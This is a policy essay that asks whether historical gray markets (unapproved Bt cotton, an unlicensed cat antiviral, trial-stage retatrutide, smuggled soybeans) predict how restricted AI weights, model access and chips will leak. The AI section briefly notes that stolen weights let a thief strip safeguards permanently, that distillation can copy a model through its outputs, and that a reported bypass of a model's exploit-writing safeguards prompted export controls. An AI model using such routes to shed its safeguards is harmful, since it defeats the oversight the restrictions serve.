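# What Gray Markets for Banned Technologies Predict About Restricted AI

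## Gray markets, restricted AI and the argument that links them

In October 2001, two Indian government scientists tested cotton in fields near Ahmedabad, Gujarat, and found a bacterial gene in it. A local company, Navbharat Seeds, had been selling the seed as an ordinary hybrid, without the approval that Indian law requires for a genetically modified crop. Gujarat officials put the planted area at nearly 11,000 acres, according to the government press note *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (Press Information Bureau, 2001).

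Similar trades have grown up around other legally restricted technologies that people wanted, among them medicines, encryption software, refrigerants and pesticides. Governments and companies now restrict some artificial intelligence too, keeping the strongest AI models, or the chips that run them, from certain countries and customers. Several policy writers think the older trades show what will happen to these newer restrictions, and expect restricted AI to get out much as the cotton did. They are arguing from analogy, and some parts of their argument could be wrong even if others are right.

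### What a gray market is

In trademark law, a gray-market good is a genuine product sold through a channel the trademark owner did not authorize. In the US Supreme Court case *K mart v. Cartier* (1988), Justice Kennedy defined it as a foreign-made good that bears a valid US trademark and is imported without the trademark holder's consent. *Parallel Imports (Gray Market Goods)*, a fact sheet from the International Trademark Association, uses "parallel imports" as another name for these goods. The legality of the trade varies by place. In the European Union, a trader may buy branded shoes in Paris and resell them in Munich without the brand owner's consent, but the owner can block shoes first sold in Argentina.

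A black market is a wider category. Auburn University's glossary entry *Black market* applies the term to any routine trade that breaks the law, whether the traders want to avoid price controls, rationing or tax, or to obtain something the government forbids.

The markets that matter for banned technologies fall somewhere between those two. They fit a looser sense of "gray market", meaning semi-open trade, outside authorised channels, in goods that people want but that are banned, unapproved or unlicensed. In *Stealth seeds*, the political scientist Ronald Herring (2007) described farmers in India and Brazil who saved, crossed, repackaged and sold modified seed beyond the reach of companies and regulators. In an essay for CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, Herring described cotton hybrids that farmers had "home-brewed" for the gray market.

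"Semi-open" is a matter of degree. The sociologists Beckert and Wehinger (*In the Shadow*, 2011) observe that most illegal market activity takes place inside legal markets. The gray market is roughly like this, since a dealer can sell unapproved seed from the same shop as the approved kind. But once a state outlaws a market, they note, it stops protecting property rights there, stops enforcing quality standards and can prosecute the people in it. Buyers have to find their own ways of telling the real product from a fake.

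Smuggled AI chips are hard to classify because they closely resemble parallel imports. The chips are genuine, the manufacturer sold them lawfully to somebody, and the trade is illegal because of where they end up. But a government restricted where the chips could go for national security reasons, whereas in the trademark cases a brand's owner wanted to protect its prices or reputation.

### Bans and missing approvals

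A prohibited good is banned outright, while an unapproved one is illegal to sell until a regulator clears it. The cotton in Gujarat was unapproved.

A genetically modified seed carries genes that scientists inserted in a laboratory, often from an unrelated species. Two inserted traits account for most of the illicit trade in such seed. The Bt trait comes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes the plant produce a toxin that kills the bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds on cotton. The trait appealed to Indian farmers, who found in 2001 that even 15 or 16 sprayings of pesticide did not control the bollworm, according to *Genetic crime*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The second trait, herbicide tolerance, lets the crop survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so that a farmer can spray the whole field instead of paying people to weed it. That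 saving matters a good deal in the cotton districts of Madhya Pradesh, where labourers often leave for Gujarat in the weeding season, according to Down To Earth's *Silent spread*.

The Press Information Bureau defined biosafety as minimising the risks to the environment and human health from handling and transferring modified organisms. Under India's 1989 rules, one committee oversaw research and small field trials, and a second, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, decided whether a crop could go on sale. In 2001 the second committee told Mahyco, a company seeking approval for its own Bt cotton, to repeat its field trials. The committee had not found Bt cotton dangerous, but nobody could lawfully sell it in the meantime.

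This distinction matters for forecasting because a regulator that has not approved a good may do so next year, and a regulator abroad may have approved it already, in which case the good has a working factory and satisfied users. Part of the gray-market demand then comes from buyers who don't want to wait, and approval can end it. Buyers of a banned good have no such prospect. A third status, unlicensed, covers goods that lack the permission of whoever owns the rights to them. Linton and Torsekar, writing for the US International Trade Commission on seed in India and China, count seeds as illegal if they violate intellectual-property law or have skipped regulatory review, and the same packet can do both.

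Most restrictions on AI amount to a lack of approval or a withheld licence. An export control usually requires a seller to get a government licence before exporting. A company's refusal to serve certain countries is a term of its contract with users, so a customer who evades it may have broken the contract without committing a crime.

### Weights, access and chips

Three different things can leak in AI, and the reasons for guarding them differ.

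The first is the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that is enough to run the model on suitable computers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private. A thief can copy weights as easily as any other file, and those of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI. That fits on a cheap portable drive. Developers have a commercial reason to guard the file, since closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They also have a security reason, since whoever holds the weights can change them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, contrasts this with tricking a model through its prompts,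 which may produce bad behaviour for a while. A thief with the weights can permanently remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version.

The second is access, which means being able to send requests to a closed model on its developer's servers, through a website or an API (the interface that other programs use). Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that a foreign adversary may not need the weights if it can query the model directly. Access also makes distillation possible, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies therefore set their own restrictions on access, which differ from one company to another. By July 2026, Anthropic was limiting the use of its models in China and Hong Kong, while Google was permitting services in Hong Kong and Singapore under policies that ban distillation, according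 to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026).

Governments were late to control access to AI models. For years the US Commerce Department held that using cloud software remotely was not an export. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented. The department was reportedly responding to a method of bypassing the safeguards on the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department relented within weeks,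 and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 1 July.

The episode was short, but businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning, as *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes. Access to a model can be cut off after a customer has bought it, unlike seed that a farmer already has in the barn.

Chips are the third. Training a leading model, or running one for many users, takes a very large number of specialised processors. The United States has restricted their export to China and some other countries under both the Biden and the Trump administrations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under most plausible regimes, someone who wanted to use AI to automate forbidden research would need both a capable model's weights and unmonitored chips. Controls on weights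 and chips therefore reinforce each other somewhat. A customer with access needs neither weights nor chips of their own, because the developer supplies both.

### The argument

Versions of the argument turn up all over the AI policy literature. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the history of dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, in support of its claim that restrictions without other governance push demand into less transparent channels. The Atlantic Council reasons from spyware, whose vendors set up subsidiaries abroad whenever one country tightened its export rules. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, recall the failed American attempt to restrict encryption software, though their main reason for expecting "constant erosion" of AI controls is that developers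 everywhere already know the core techniques. Put in its general form, the argument runs:

1. A ban or a missing approval leaves strong demand unmet.
2. Some of the supply lies outside the control's reach.
3. The authorities cannot stop the trade, or will not.
4. Restricted AI resembles these goods in the respects that made the first three statements true of them.

Therefore restricted AI will leak widely.

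The first premise depends on more than desire. Beckert and Wehinger give two conditions for buyers to enter an illegal market. Either no legal market exists or the illegal good is cheaper, and the buyer must be willing to accept the risk and moral discomfort. A decent legal substitute therefore weakens the premise. In AI, the substitutes are open-weight models, which Kapoor and Narayanan say are at most a few months behind closed models. Someone who can download a nearly equal model has little reason to pay a smuggler, but the restriction has then also achieved less than intended.

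Beckert and Wehinger say that a seller needs to expect a profit and be able to produce or move the good while evading the police. How hard that is depends heavily on the good. Anyone who holds a copyable good, such as a software file or seed that breeds true, can easily make more, so one leak may supply everyone. A consumable good, such as a refrigerant, runs out, so the smuggler has to keep bringing in more. The difficulty also depends on whether the supply has a chokepoint, a stage with so few participants that controlling them controls the trade. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, and see no such physical bottleneck in AI. Model weights can be copied, but chips wear out or become outdated, and few firms can make the best ones, so the second premise could easily hold for weights and fail for chips.

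The third premise combines two claims that lead to different forecasts. If the authorities *cannot* stop a trade, a more determined government would also fail. If they *will not*, because enforcement would anger farmers, patients or an important industry, the case is evidence about politics, and a more determined government might do much better. Each past case must be classified as one or the other before it can inform forecasts about AI, where governments say national security is at stake.

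Nearly all the difficulty is in the fourth premise. In an argument from analogy, we note that a source and a target are alike in certain known ways, and conclude that some further feature of the source probably belongs to the target too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that the likenesses lend such a conclusion some degree of support but never make it certain. The entry borrows a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse between horizontal relations, which are the likenesses between source and target, and vertical relations, which are the connections, such as causal ones, among features within each. Its example is the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought the other planets might harbour life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These horizontal likenesses are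 real, but Reid had no good account of the vertical relations, so he could not say which of these features, if any, made the Earth habitable.

By the same test, the fact that a holder can cheaply copy either cotton seed or model weights strongly supports the analogy, provided cheap copying is what defeated the regulators in the cotton case. It matters little that both are "dual-use", or both useful and controversial. Differences count too, and a large one is that an AI provider can switch off a customer's access. Comparing several gray markets also helps, because if some controls worked and others did not, the pattern may show which features caused the difference.

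### What "leak" and "held" could mean

People who agree on every fact about a past case can still disagree about whether the control failed. Suppose an export rule stops nine of every ten smuggled chips. That is a serious problem for a state that wants to train a leading model on a cluster of perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, but not for a small group that needs eight. Now suppose a developer's security stops nine of every ten attempts to steal a model's weights. The success rate is the same, but it would be odd to say that this control had held, because the tenth thief gets the whole model and can copy it without limit.

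"Leak" can mean that one unauthorised person got the good once, or that it reached the people the restriction was meant to exclude, in useful quantity. The second meaning is what matters for policy, though with model weights a single unauthorised copy can lead to widespread access within hours. A leak can also happen by two routes. The restricted good itself may get out, or the excluded people may gain the same *capability* another way, for instance when a rival developer builds and publishes an equally capable model. Smuggling cases are evidence about the first route but offer little evidence about the second.

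A control may have "held" in at least three senses. It may have cut the quantity traded, delayed the spread, or kept the good from particular users while others got it. A control can succeed in one sense and fail in another. For example, one that only delays the spread will look like a failure to anyone who counts copies ten years later.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that delay is the realistic goal. She separates frontier targets, the most advanced systems at a given time, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. Toner concludes that controls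 cannot keep a fixed capability scarce indefinitely but can lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might cause a few months' delay, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about how much effort restrictions deserve. Much of the disagreement is about how useful a few months would be, which cannot be determined from the history of smuggling.

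Policymakers also don't always say which sense they mean. Discussing the American rules on chips, Toner told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". Without a stated goal, people can judge the controls a success or a failure from the same number of smuggled chips.

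## Unapproved drugs and the demand a ban leaves unmet

Medicines are a favourable case for the argument's first premise, that a ban or a missing approval leaves strong demand unmet, because a patient or the owner of a dying pet may have no alternative. Many AI customers can make do with a slightly worse product, so if the premise needs qualifying for medicines, it will probably need more qualifying for AI.

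### What enforcement does to price and quantity

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers react to price. It is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price, and it is normally negative because people buy less when the price rises. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 1% price rise cuts purchases by about 0.5%. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1.

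*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) models what happens when a government pursues the sellers of an illegal good. Many sellers compete, so the price settles at the cost of supplying one unit. Enforcement raises that cost because sellers lose some stock to seizures, risk fines or prison, and spend money to avoid detection. Avoiding detection also means working less efficiently and doing without courts to enforce contracts. Buyers pay for all of this through higher prices, so they buy less, by an amount that depends on the elasticity of demand.

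Suppose that buyers take 1,000 units a month at $100 each, and that the elasticity is constant at −0.5. If enforcement raises the price by 50%, to $150, the quantity is multiplied by 1.5 to the power −0.5, or about 0.816. Buyers then take about 816 units, roughly 18% fewer. (The shortcut of multiplying the elasticity by the price change, which would give a cut of 25%, is accurate only for small changes.) Total spending rises by roughly 22%, from $100,000 to about $122,000. With an elasticity of −2, the same price rise would cut the quantity by 56% and total spending by a third.

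So an illegal trade can take in more money while selling fewer goods. Anyone who judges a control by the dollar value of smuggling, whether of drugs or AI chips, could therefore mistake a fall in the quantity smuggled for a rise. Sellers in the model only cover their costs, so the extra $22,000 goes toward concealment, lost stock and other costs of supplying illegally. When demand is inelastic, enforcement draws resources into the trade even as it reduces the quantity sold.

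The −0.5 figure is only an illustration. Estimates for illegal drugs centre on about that value, but Becker and colleagues considered none of them reliable, because data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce. They add that demand for an addictive good is more elastic in the long run than in the short run. There is no good reason to apply the figure to weight-loss injections, let alone to AI. The mechanism is more general, but it requires each extra unit to cost the seller something to supply, as is the case for a vial or a chip but hardly for a copied file.

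### The price gap

The price gap is one rough sign of unmet demand. It is the gray-market price divided by the price of the legal good, or of the nearest legal substitute if the good has no legal version. A price gap of 3 means buyers pay three times as much for something they cannot get lawfully. If the gap is 0.3, the gray market is cheaper, so at least part of the unmet demand is for a lower price.

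The ratio of a drug's gray-market price to the price of its legal substitute can be hard to measure. It is undefined if no legal substitute exists, and the gray-market price may vary enormously from one seller to the next. Athletech News' *Wild West of Untested Peptides Has Americans Paying in Crypto* describes a man who paid $240 for roughly a year's supply of what the vendor called retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug. An American reseller would have charged him $300 a month, or fifteen times as much over the year. Whether the drug is cheaper or more expensive than its legal substitute could depend on which of those two prices is used.

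Becker and colleagues define a "full price" that adds the inconvenience and legal risk a government imposes on users to the cash price. Buyers of gray-market medicine also risk getting a vial that contains the wrong substance or bacteria. A cheap gray-market drug may therefore have a much higher full price for a cautious buyer than for a reckless one.

### A cat medicine that its owner did not sell

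Feline infectious peritonitis (FIP) develops when a common cat coronavirus mutates inside the animal. It kills between 0.3% and 1.4% of the world's cats each year, and until recently it killed almost every cat that developed it. In 2018 researchers reported that an antiviral compound, GS-441524, was highly effective in ten laboratory cats they had deliberately infected. A trial in 31 pet cats, published by the same group the following year, indicated that the disease was reversible.

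The pharmaceutical company Gilead held the patent on GS-441524, a close chemical relative of remdesivir, its antiviral for humans. Gilead stopped developing GS-441524 for cats, possibly because it wanted to keep exploring such compounds against human viruses. Owners could read about a treatment that nobody would lawfully sell them, and unlicensed manufacturers began supplying their own versions over the internet.

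*Unlicensed GS-441524-Like Antiviral Therapy Can Be Effective for at-Home Treatment* (Jones, Novicoff and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of buyers, led from Ohio State University. Researchers circulated a questionnaire through a large social-media group that helped cat owners obtain and use the drug, and gathered 393 usable cases between July and October 2020. Owners had paid $4,920 on average, with a median of $4,000 and a range from $500 to $21,000. At the time of the survey, 380 of the cats (96.7%) were alive. Owners reported that 54.0% were cured, and another 43.3% were in the twelve-week observation period that follows treatment. About one cat in eight had relapsed at some point.

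Only 8.7% of these people said a vet had significantly helped them give the drug, and about a quarter had no veterinary help at all after the initial diagnosis. Some vets stayed away because they feared losing their licences. The group's volunteers provided some of the missing help. They wanted to see laboratory results before an owner began treatment, and they reportedly tracked each cat's blood values on a spreadsheet.

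The survival figure is not a cure rate. The researchers recruited owners through a group that distributes the drug, and an owner whose cat died in the first week had less reason to stay in the group and fill in a half-hour questionnaire. Vets had used varying criteria to diagnose FIP, which is difficult to confirm in a living cat, so some cats may have had something else. Nobody could check what was in the vials. Many cats had not finished the observation period and could still relapse. However, the study excluded cats that were still in treatment but included cats that had died during treatment, which by itself would probably make survival look lower than it was.

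The survey is more reliable as evidence of demand, which doesn't depend on the 96.7% being exact. Several hundred people paid thousands of dollars, without legal protection and often without a vet, for a product of unknown origin. They had decent reason to think it would work, and no lawful alternative. But the average of $4,920 comes only from people who bought, and leaves out owners who gave up because of the price. The survey therefore cannot show how much demand there would have been at $500 or how far it would fall at $10,000, which is the information needed to estimate elasticity.

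The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) then opened a partial legal route. In May 2024 it announced that it did not intend to enforce its approval requirements against GS-441524 when a pharmacy compounds the drug (prepares it to order) on a vet's prescription for a particular cat with FIP. It also corrected social media posts that had called the coming products legal. The products were still unapproved drugs, and the agency was only declining to act against them under certain conditions.

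An owner with a willing vet could now avoid most of the risks of the underground product, and vets had less to fear too. If owners had bought illegally only because no other source existed, underground sales should have fallen sharply after the announcement. If price had been just as important, much of the trade should have survived wherever the pharmacy version cost more. The change also made it possible for the first time to compare the underground price with a pharmacy price.

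### Retatrutide, on sale while still in trials

The second case involves far more people and a much weaker medical need. Retatrutide is a weekly injection that Eli Lilly is developing to treat obesity. It is a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that acts on three hormone receptors. The older drug semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) acts on one of these, and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) acts on two.

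In June 2023 Lilly announced results from a trial of retatrutide in 338 adults. Those on the highest dose lost an average of 24% of their body weight in 48 weeks. Within months, hundreds of merchants were offering the drug to Americans, according to *The “Miracle Drug” and the Peptide Craze Breaking the FDA* (Whoriskey, 2026), a report for the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen.

Retatrutide was still investigational on 7 December 2026, and no regulator anywhere has approved it. Eli Lilly's *What to know about retatrutide* (2026), updated in October, states that nobody can legally sell it for human use. Lilly plans to apply for American approval in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Lilly, with new data, to seek FDA approval of obesity drug retatrutide* (Jensen, 2026). The FDA had no application to consider in August 2026, when *Unapproved obesity drug spawns a black market frenzy*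 (Reed, 2026) described the trade.

The trade is a very good example of "semi-open." Sellers label the product for research only on their websites and warn against human use, but influencers who work as sales affiliates tell their followers how to inject it. Legitimate laboratories make very few of the purchases.

With both drugs, the company that owned the molecule kept control of its own stock, but other manufacturers made copies. A patent has to disclose the invention, so a capable chemist can often reproduce a drug without taking anything from its owner. The closest parallel in AI is a rival developer building a similar model rather than a thief copying the weights.

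The size of the peptide trade is uncertain. The best series comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. *I bought peptides with crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reported that peptide vendors received $32 million in cryptocurrency in the first quarter of 2026, up 700% from a year earlier. In 2024 they had received roughly $1 million a quarter, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The $100M ‘gray market’ of peptides*. Blockhead's *Chainalysis* (2026) puts the rise over the previous quarter alone at 159%. A month later, Axios' *Chinese fentanyl makers find new U.S. market in peptides* (2026) attributed a lower first-quarter figure to Chainalysis, $27 million, but a similar rise of nearly 150%.

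These figures cover all peptides, not just retatrutide, and leave out payments by card, bank transfer or cash. Some of the growth may be existing trade that moved to cryptocurrency, because banks and card networks mostly refuse this business. And as the elasticity example showed, receipts depend on price as well as quantity. Still, payment habits or prices would have to shift implausibly far to explain a rise of this size without an increase in buyers.

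Buyers seem to have become less careful as their numbers grew. Chainalysis estimated that spending per buyer on independent purity tests fell by 88%, even though one Czech laboratory was doing more tests. Buyers relied on vendors' certificates, which often do not cover sterility. Becker's Hospital Review describes two Brooklyn corner shops that openly sold vials labelled as retatrutide. The laboratory named on the purity certificates confirmed that the certificates were fake, and the test data on them were for tirzepatide.

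The early buyers of an unapproved drug are often enthusiasts who read trial results and pay for tests, while later buyers may have found it on TikTok. This change in who buys the drug could explain the fall in testing per buyer, even if no individual began testing less. Demand did not depend on buyers having good evidence of quality. Demand for AI access could likewise persist without such evidence when resellers substitute a weaker model for the one they advertise.

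The FDA received 10 reports of adverse events associated with retatrutide in 2025, four of which involved hospitalisation. By Whoriskey's count, it received 26 in the first five months of 2026, 11 of which involved hospitalisation. CBS News' *Two deaths were reported to the FDA* also reports two deaths, both unverified. Such reports do not establish that the drug or a contaminant was the cause, and they omit people who never contacted the agency. News of the reports has not visibly deterred buyers.

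### Warning letters

The FDA has relied mainly on warning letters, formal notices that tell a company it is breaking the law. Starting in December 2024, it sent 14 letters to companies that sold retatrutide and advertised its supposed benefits. When Public Citizen checked on the companies in May 2026, 11 of the 14 were still advertising retatrutide or other unapproved peptides, and 8 were still selling retatrutide. A month after one company's letter, a woman associated with the company posted a video assuring customers that it was still operating.

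Public Citizen campaigns for stricter enforcement, but its count is simple and anyone could repeat it. The count also shows some success, since six of the 14 had stopped selling retatrutide and three had stopped advertising unapproved peptides altogether. *FDA puts former Rancho Santa Fe pharmacist on notice* (Grabish, 2026) reports that a former pharmacist in California agreed in July 2026 to stop selling unapproved weight-loss injections online after a letter. It is hard to say how much the letters contributed, because sellers in this market come and go anyway, and the count doesn't compare these sellers with any who received no letter.

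Even if all 14 companies had obeyed and closed, little would have changed. More than 100 companies appear to be selling retatrutide, and one testing service lists 179, so customers could have bought it from another website at about the same price. In the economic model, a letter affects the market only if it raises the cost of supply for sellers in general, and a letter with no punishment behind it hardly does so.

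The government also has stronger tools, since the FDA can work with the Justice Department to seize goods, obtain injunctions and prosecute. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged the owners of a New Jersey peptide company whose "research" labels they considered a sham. Another company kept selling after receiving letters in 2022 and 2024, and faced charges in October 2025, more than three years after the agency first contacted its owner. In February 2026 prosecutors charged a Florida man with selling retatrutide. *5 Things to Know About the FDA's Peptide Reversal* (Atta, 2026) reports that Connecticut forced one peptide seller to shut down in 2025 and that Alabama's attorney general obtained a restraining order against another. Lilly has also sued six outlets, according to CBS News' *Eli Lilly takes aim at illicit market for its experimental weight-loss drug*.

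These actions can close individual businesses, but there have been few of them relative to the number of sellers, partly for political reasons and partly because the FDA has limited capacity. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who oversees the FDA, calls himself "a big fan of peptides" and has argued that the agency should end its "war" on them. A former FDA attorney told Public Citizen that a credible deterrent would require many more lawyers and the power to act without going through the Justice Department. Because the government has not seriously tried to stop the retatrutide trade, the case is weak evidence that a government *cannot* stop such a trade.

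Border checks also stop few of these shipments. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, an advocacy group opposed to counterfeit drugs, examined records of 167 peptide shipments to the United States in May and June 2026. The group's *Tens of thousands of units of retatrutide* traces 23% of them to facilities that the group identified as illegitimate manufacturers, but officials refused entry to only 4% of the 167. One shipment was declared as 222,930 pieces of retatrutide. The group also found that suppliers had moved towards newer compounds as scrutiny of semaglutide and tirzepatide increased. If that is right, pressure on the older drugs may have helped create the supply of newer ones.

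### What a legal substitute does to demand

The two drugs differ most in whether buyers had a lawful alternative. Before 2024, the owner of a cat with FIP had no lawful treatment. Someone who wants to lose weight can ask a doctor for Wegovy or Zepbound, both of which work well. There is still a large trade in retatrutide, which suggests that a decent substitute is not enough to remove the demand.

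Legal and illegal sales have grown together. Doctors wrote more than 2 million prescriptions for a pill form of Wegovy in the months after its launch in January 2026, and the chief executive of its maker, Novo Nordisk, gave some of the credit to general enthusiasm for peptides. The gray market might have grown even faster without this legal substitute, but the pill did not end the trade, probably for several reasons.

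Zepbound is less effective for weight loss than retatrutide. *Lilly's retatrutide is the first therapy to deliver superior weight loss* reports a trial that compared the two directly. After 80 weeks, patients on retatrutide had lost 25.7% of their body weight, against 20.3% for those on Zepbound. A buyer who has heard that a better drug exists may not want to wait for it, although the trial's result applies only to a vial that really contains retatrutide.

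Even if retatrutide were approved, buyers would need a prescription to get it legally. Part of the gray-market audience is young men who want to look leaner, and many of them presumably wouldn't qualify for an obesity drug. Approval would help patients who just don't want to wait for it, so the gray market might shrink without disappearing.

Compounding pharmacies have offered cheaper copies of semaglutide and tirzepatide, but the FDA has been narrowing that option. In February 2026 it announced restrictions on the ingredients of mass-marketed copies, saying that compounding should serve individual medical needs or shortages. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports that the agency later warned a major compounding pharmacy for making copies in "inordinate amounts". The FDA has safety reasons for these limits, but some patients who lose the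 cheaper copies may well turn to the gray market instead of paying for the brand.

Becker and colleagues consider a government that legalises a good, taxes it, and still punishes anyone who sells it untaxed. In theory, if the tax leaves the legal price just below the cost of underground supply, underground sellers either go out of business or become legal. Consumption can even be lower than under a ban, because the government can set the tax high. This result depends on punishment keeping underground costs up and on the ban itself having deterred few buyers.

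The paper also assumes that illegal producers are less efficient than legal ones. For copied medicines, the reverse may be true, because the copyist does not pay for clinical trials, factory inspections or patent rights. An approved drug could therefore remain more expensive than the illegal copy, and buyers who care mainly about price would have little reason to switch.

A better test may come from the FDA's treatment of other peptides. Kennedy announced in February 2026 that about 14 of 19 restricted peptides would return to the category that lets pharmacies compound them on prescription. In July an advisory panel backed six of the seven peptides before it, against the advice of FDA scientists. The panel had eight new members, most of whom had financial ties to businesses that sell or administer peptides. Its vote does not bind the agency, and the required rulemaking could take 12 to 24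 months, according to Atta. Retatrutide is not on the list, so if the rules change, it will remain unavailable by prescription while some other peptides become available. Comparing their gray-market sales would then show fairly directly how legal supply affects them.

Both drugs are well known because an illegal trade grew up around them, so they can't show how often unmet demand leads to such a trade. It probably matters a good deal that each is a molecule that an ordinary chemical manufacturer can make and mail in a small package. Hospitals can also treat cancer by re-engineering a patient's own immune cells. Patients may want that treatment just as badly, but it would be far harder to copy and sell online. Demand creates an opportunity for sellers, and the second premise concerns whether anyone can take it.

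Open-weight AI models should draw away some of the smugglers' customers. They should also make the remaining customers' demand more elastic by giving them an alternative, so a given rise in the illegal price will deter more of them. But the customers who stay despite a good substitute are likely to be those to whom the restricted models' extra capability matters most. An office that summarises documents can easily use a model that is a few months old. Someone looking for software flaws that defenders have not yet found may not be able to, and the restrictions on the strongest models were meant to exclude such users.

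## Smuggled soybeans and encryption software as goods that copy themselves

Each vial of retatrutide has to come from a chemist, so dealers would eventually run out if a government shut every factory. Modified soybeans and encryption software can be copied, so a single leak may be enough to satisfy the second premise, that some of the supply is beyond the control's reach.

In the 1990s, Brazil tried to keep out a genetically modified soybean, and the United States tried to stop the export of strong encryption software. Both governments had given up by 2005, but their controls probably slowed the spread of the seed and the software. In Brazil, the seed's developer also found a way to charge for copies it could not prevent.

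### How fast saved seed multiplies

Soybeans breed true, so a farmer can replant part of the harvest without losing yield (Peschard and Randeria, *Taking Monsanto to court*, 2020). Hybrid cotton is much harder to copy because it does not breed true. Schnepf's *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (2003), a briefing for the US Congress, assumes that a farmer sows 75 kilograms of seed per hectare and harvests 2.8 tonnes, or about 37 kilograms for each kilogram sown.

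Suppose a smuggler brings in one tonne of seed, enough for about 13 hectares, and farmers replant everything they harvest. The first harvest is 37 tonnes, the second about 1,400, the third about 52,000 and the fourth about 1.9 million. That is enough to sow 26 million hectares, more than Brazil planted with soybeans in 2007–08.

Farmers sell most of their crop. If they keep or trade only a tenth of it as seed, the stock grows 3.7-fold a season instead of 37-fold, and one tonne takes about ten seasons to produce a harvest of several million tonnes. But 100 tonnes, a few truckloads, would produce about 2.7 million tonnes in the sixth season and 10 million in the seventh.

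By the same figures, a harvest of 6 million tonnes, roughly what Brazil's government thought farmers were growing illegally in 2003, takes about 160,000 tonnes of seed. Farmers could get that seed by holding back less than 3% of the previous crop. If soybeans did not copy themselves, smugglers would have had to haul all of it over the border every year.

The Brazilian crop almost certainly descended from more than one truckload, since the smuggling went on for years. But after the first few seasons, sealing the border completely would not have ended the planting.

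### Brazil's ban and how it ended

The soybeans were Monsanto's Roundup Ready variety, which tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. Argentina approved them in 1996, according to Franke, Greco and colleagues (2009) in *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy in Brazil*. Monsanto had no patent there. Argentine law required farmers to use certified seed, but the government did not enforce it. Growers freely saved and resold Roundup Ready seed, creating a large black market that kept the price down. According to Schnepf, Brazil's smuggled seed came from that black market.

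*Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (Agência Brasil, 2003) reports that by March 2003 some farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, had been planting smuggled seed for six years. They must have started around 1997, when the soybeans were unapproved but no Brazilian court had yet ruled on them.

Brazil's biosafety commission approved the soybeans in September 1998. Greenpeace and IDEC, a consumer group, challenged the approval in court, arguing mainly that nobody had carried out the environmental impact assessment the law required. Schnepf writes that a lower court suspended the approval in 1999, before any lawful planting had begun, though Franke and colleagues date the ban to December 1998. The appeal went to three judges. One of them publicly favoured planting in February 2002, but the panel still had no majority decision in October 2003.

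Farmers planted modified soybeans without waiting for the courts to rule. In March 2003 the agriculture ministry estimated the modified crop at about 6 million tonnes out of 49 million, most of it in Rio Grande do Sul. Estimates of an illegal crop are bound to be rough, and others from the same year ranged from 10% to 30% of the national harvest. In Rio Grande do Sul the share may have reached 80%. The state's government had wanted to keep modified crops out, but its soy growers feared losing out to Argentina and the United States. A ban is much easier to enforce when the people it restricts have their own reasons to obey. In Paraná, another southern state, the main farm-business groups supported their government's opposition to the crop because they sold to Europe and worried about losing those buyers.

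By then China, the largest importer of soybeans, was also pressing Brazil for an answer. It had decided to accept modified beans only if the exporting country had approved them, and in January 2003 it turned down Brazil's first application. In late March the Brazilian government issued a temporary measure that let farmers sell the crop they had just grown. A second, in September, let them plant modified soybeans for one more season, but only from seed they already had, and anyone who wanted to sell the crop had to sign a pledge not to buy seed of untraced origin. A further measure covered the next season, and the Biosafety Law of March 2005 then authorised planting and sale permanently, as Lopes Rodrigues, Salgueiro Lage and Guimarães Vasconcellos (2013) describe in *Implication of Legal References on Technological Dissemination*.

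The government legalised the soybean because farmers were already growing it, without first weighing the crop's merits.

Schnepf reports that Brazil's agriculture minister, who favoured legal planting of modified soybeans, and its environment minister, who opposed it, agreed that strict enforcement would mean burning the crop and jailing growers for one to three years, which would badly hurt Brazilian farming. So by 2003 enforcement was physically possible but politically close to unthinkable. It had probably been more feasible in 1997, when inspectors would have faced scattered fields and a small group of offenders. When users can multiply a good themselves, each season of hesitation creates more people who would lose by enforcement, and a government that was at first only unwilling to enforce a ban gradually becomes almost unable to.

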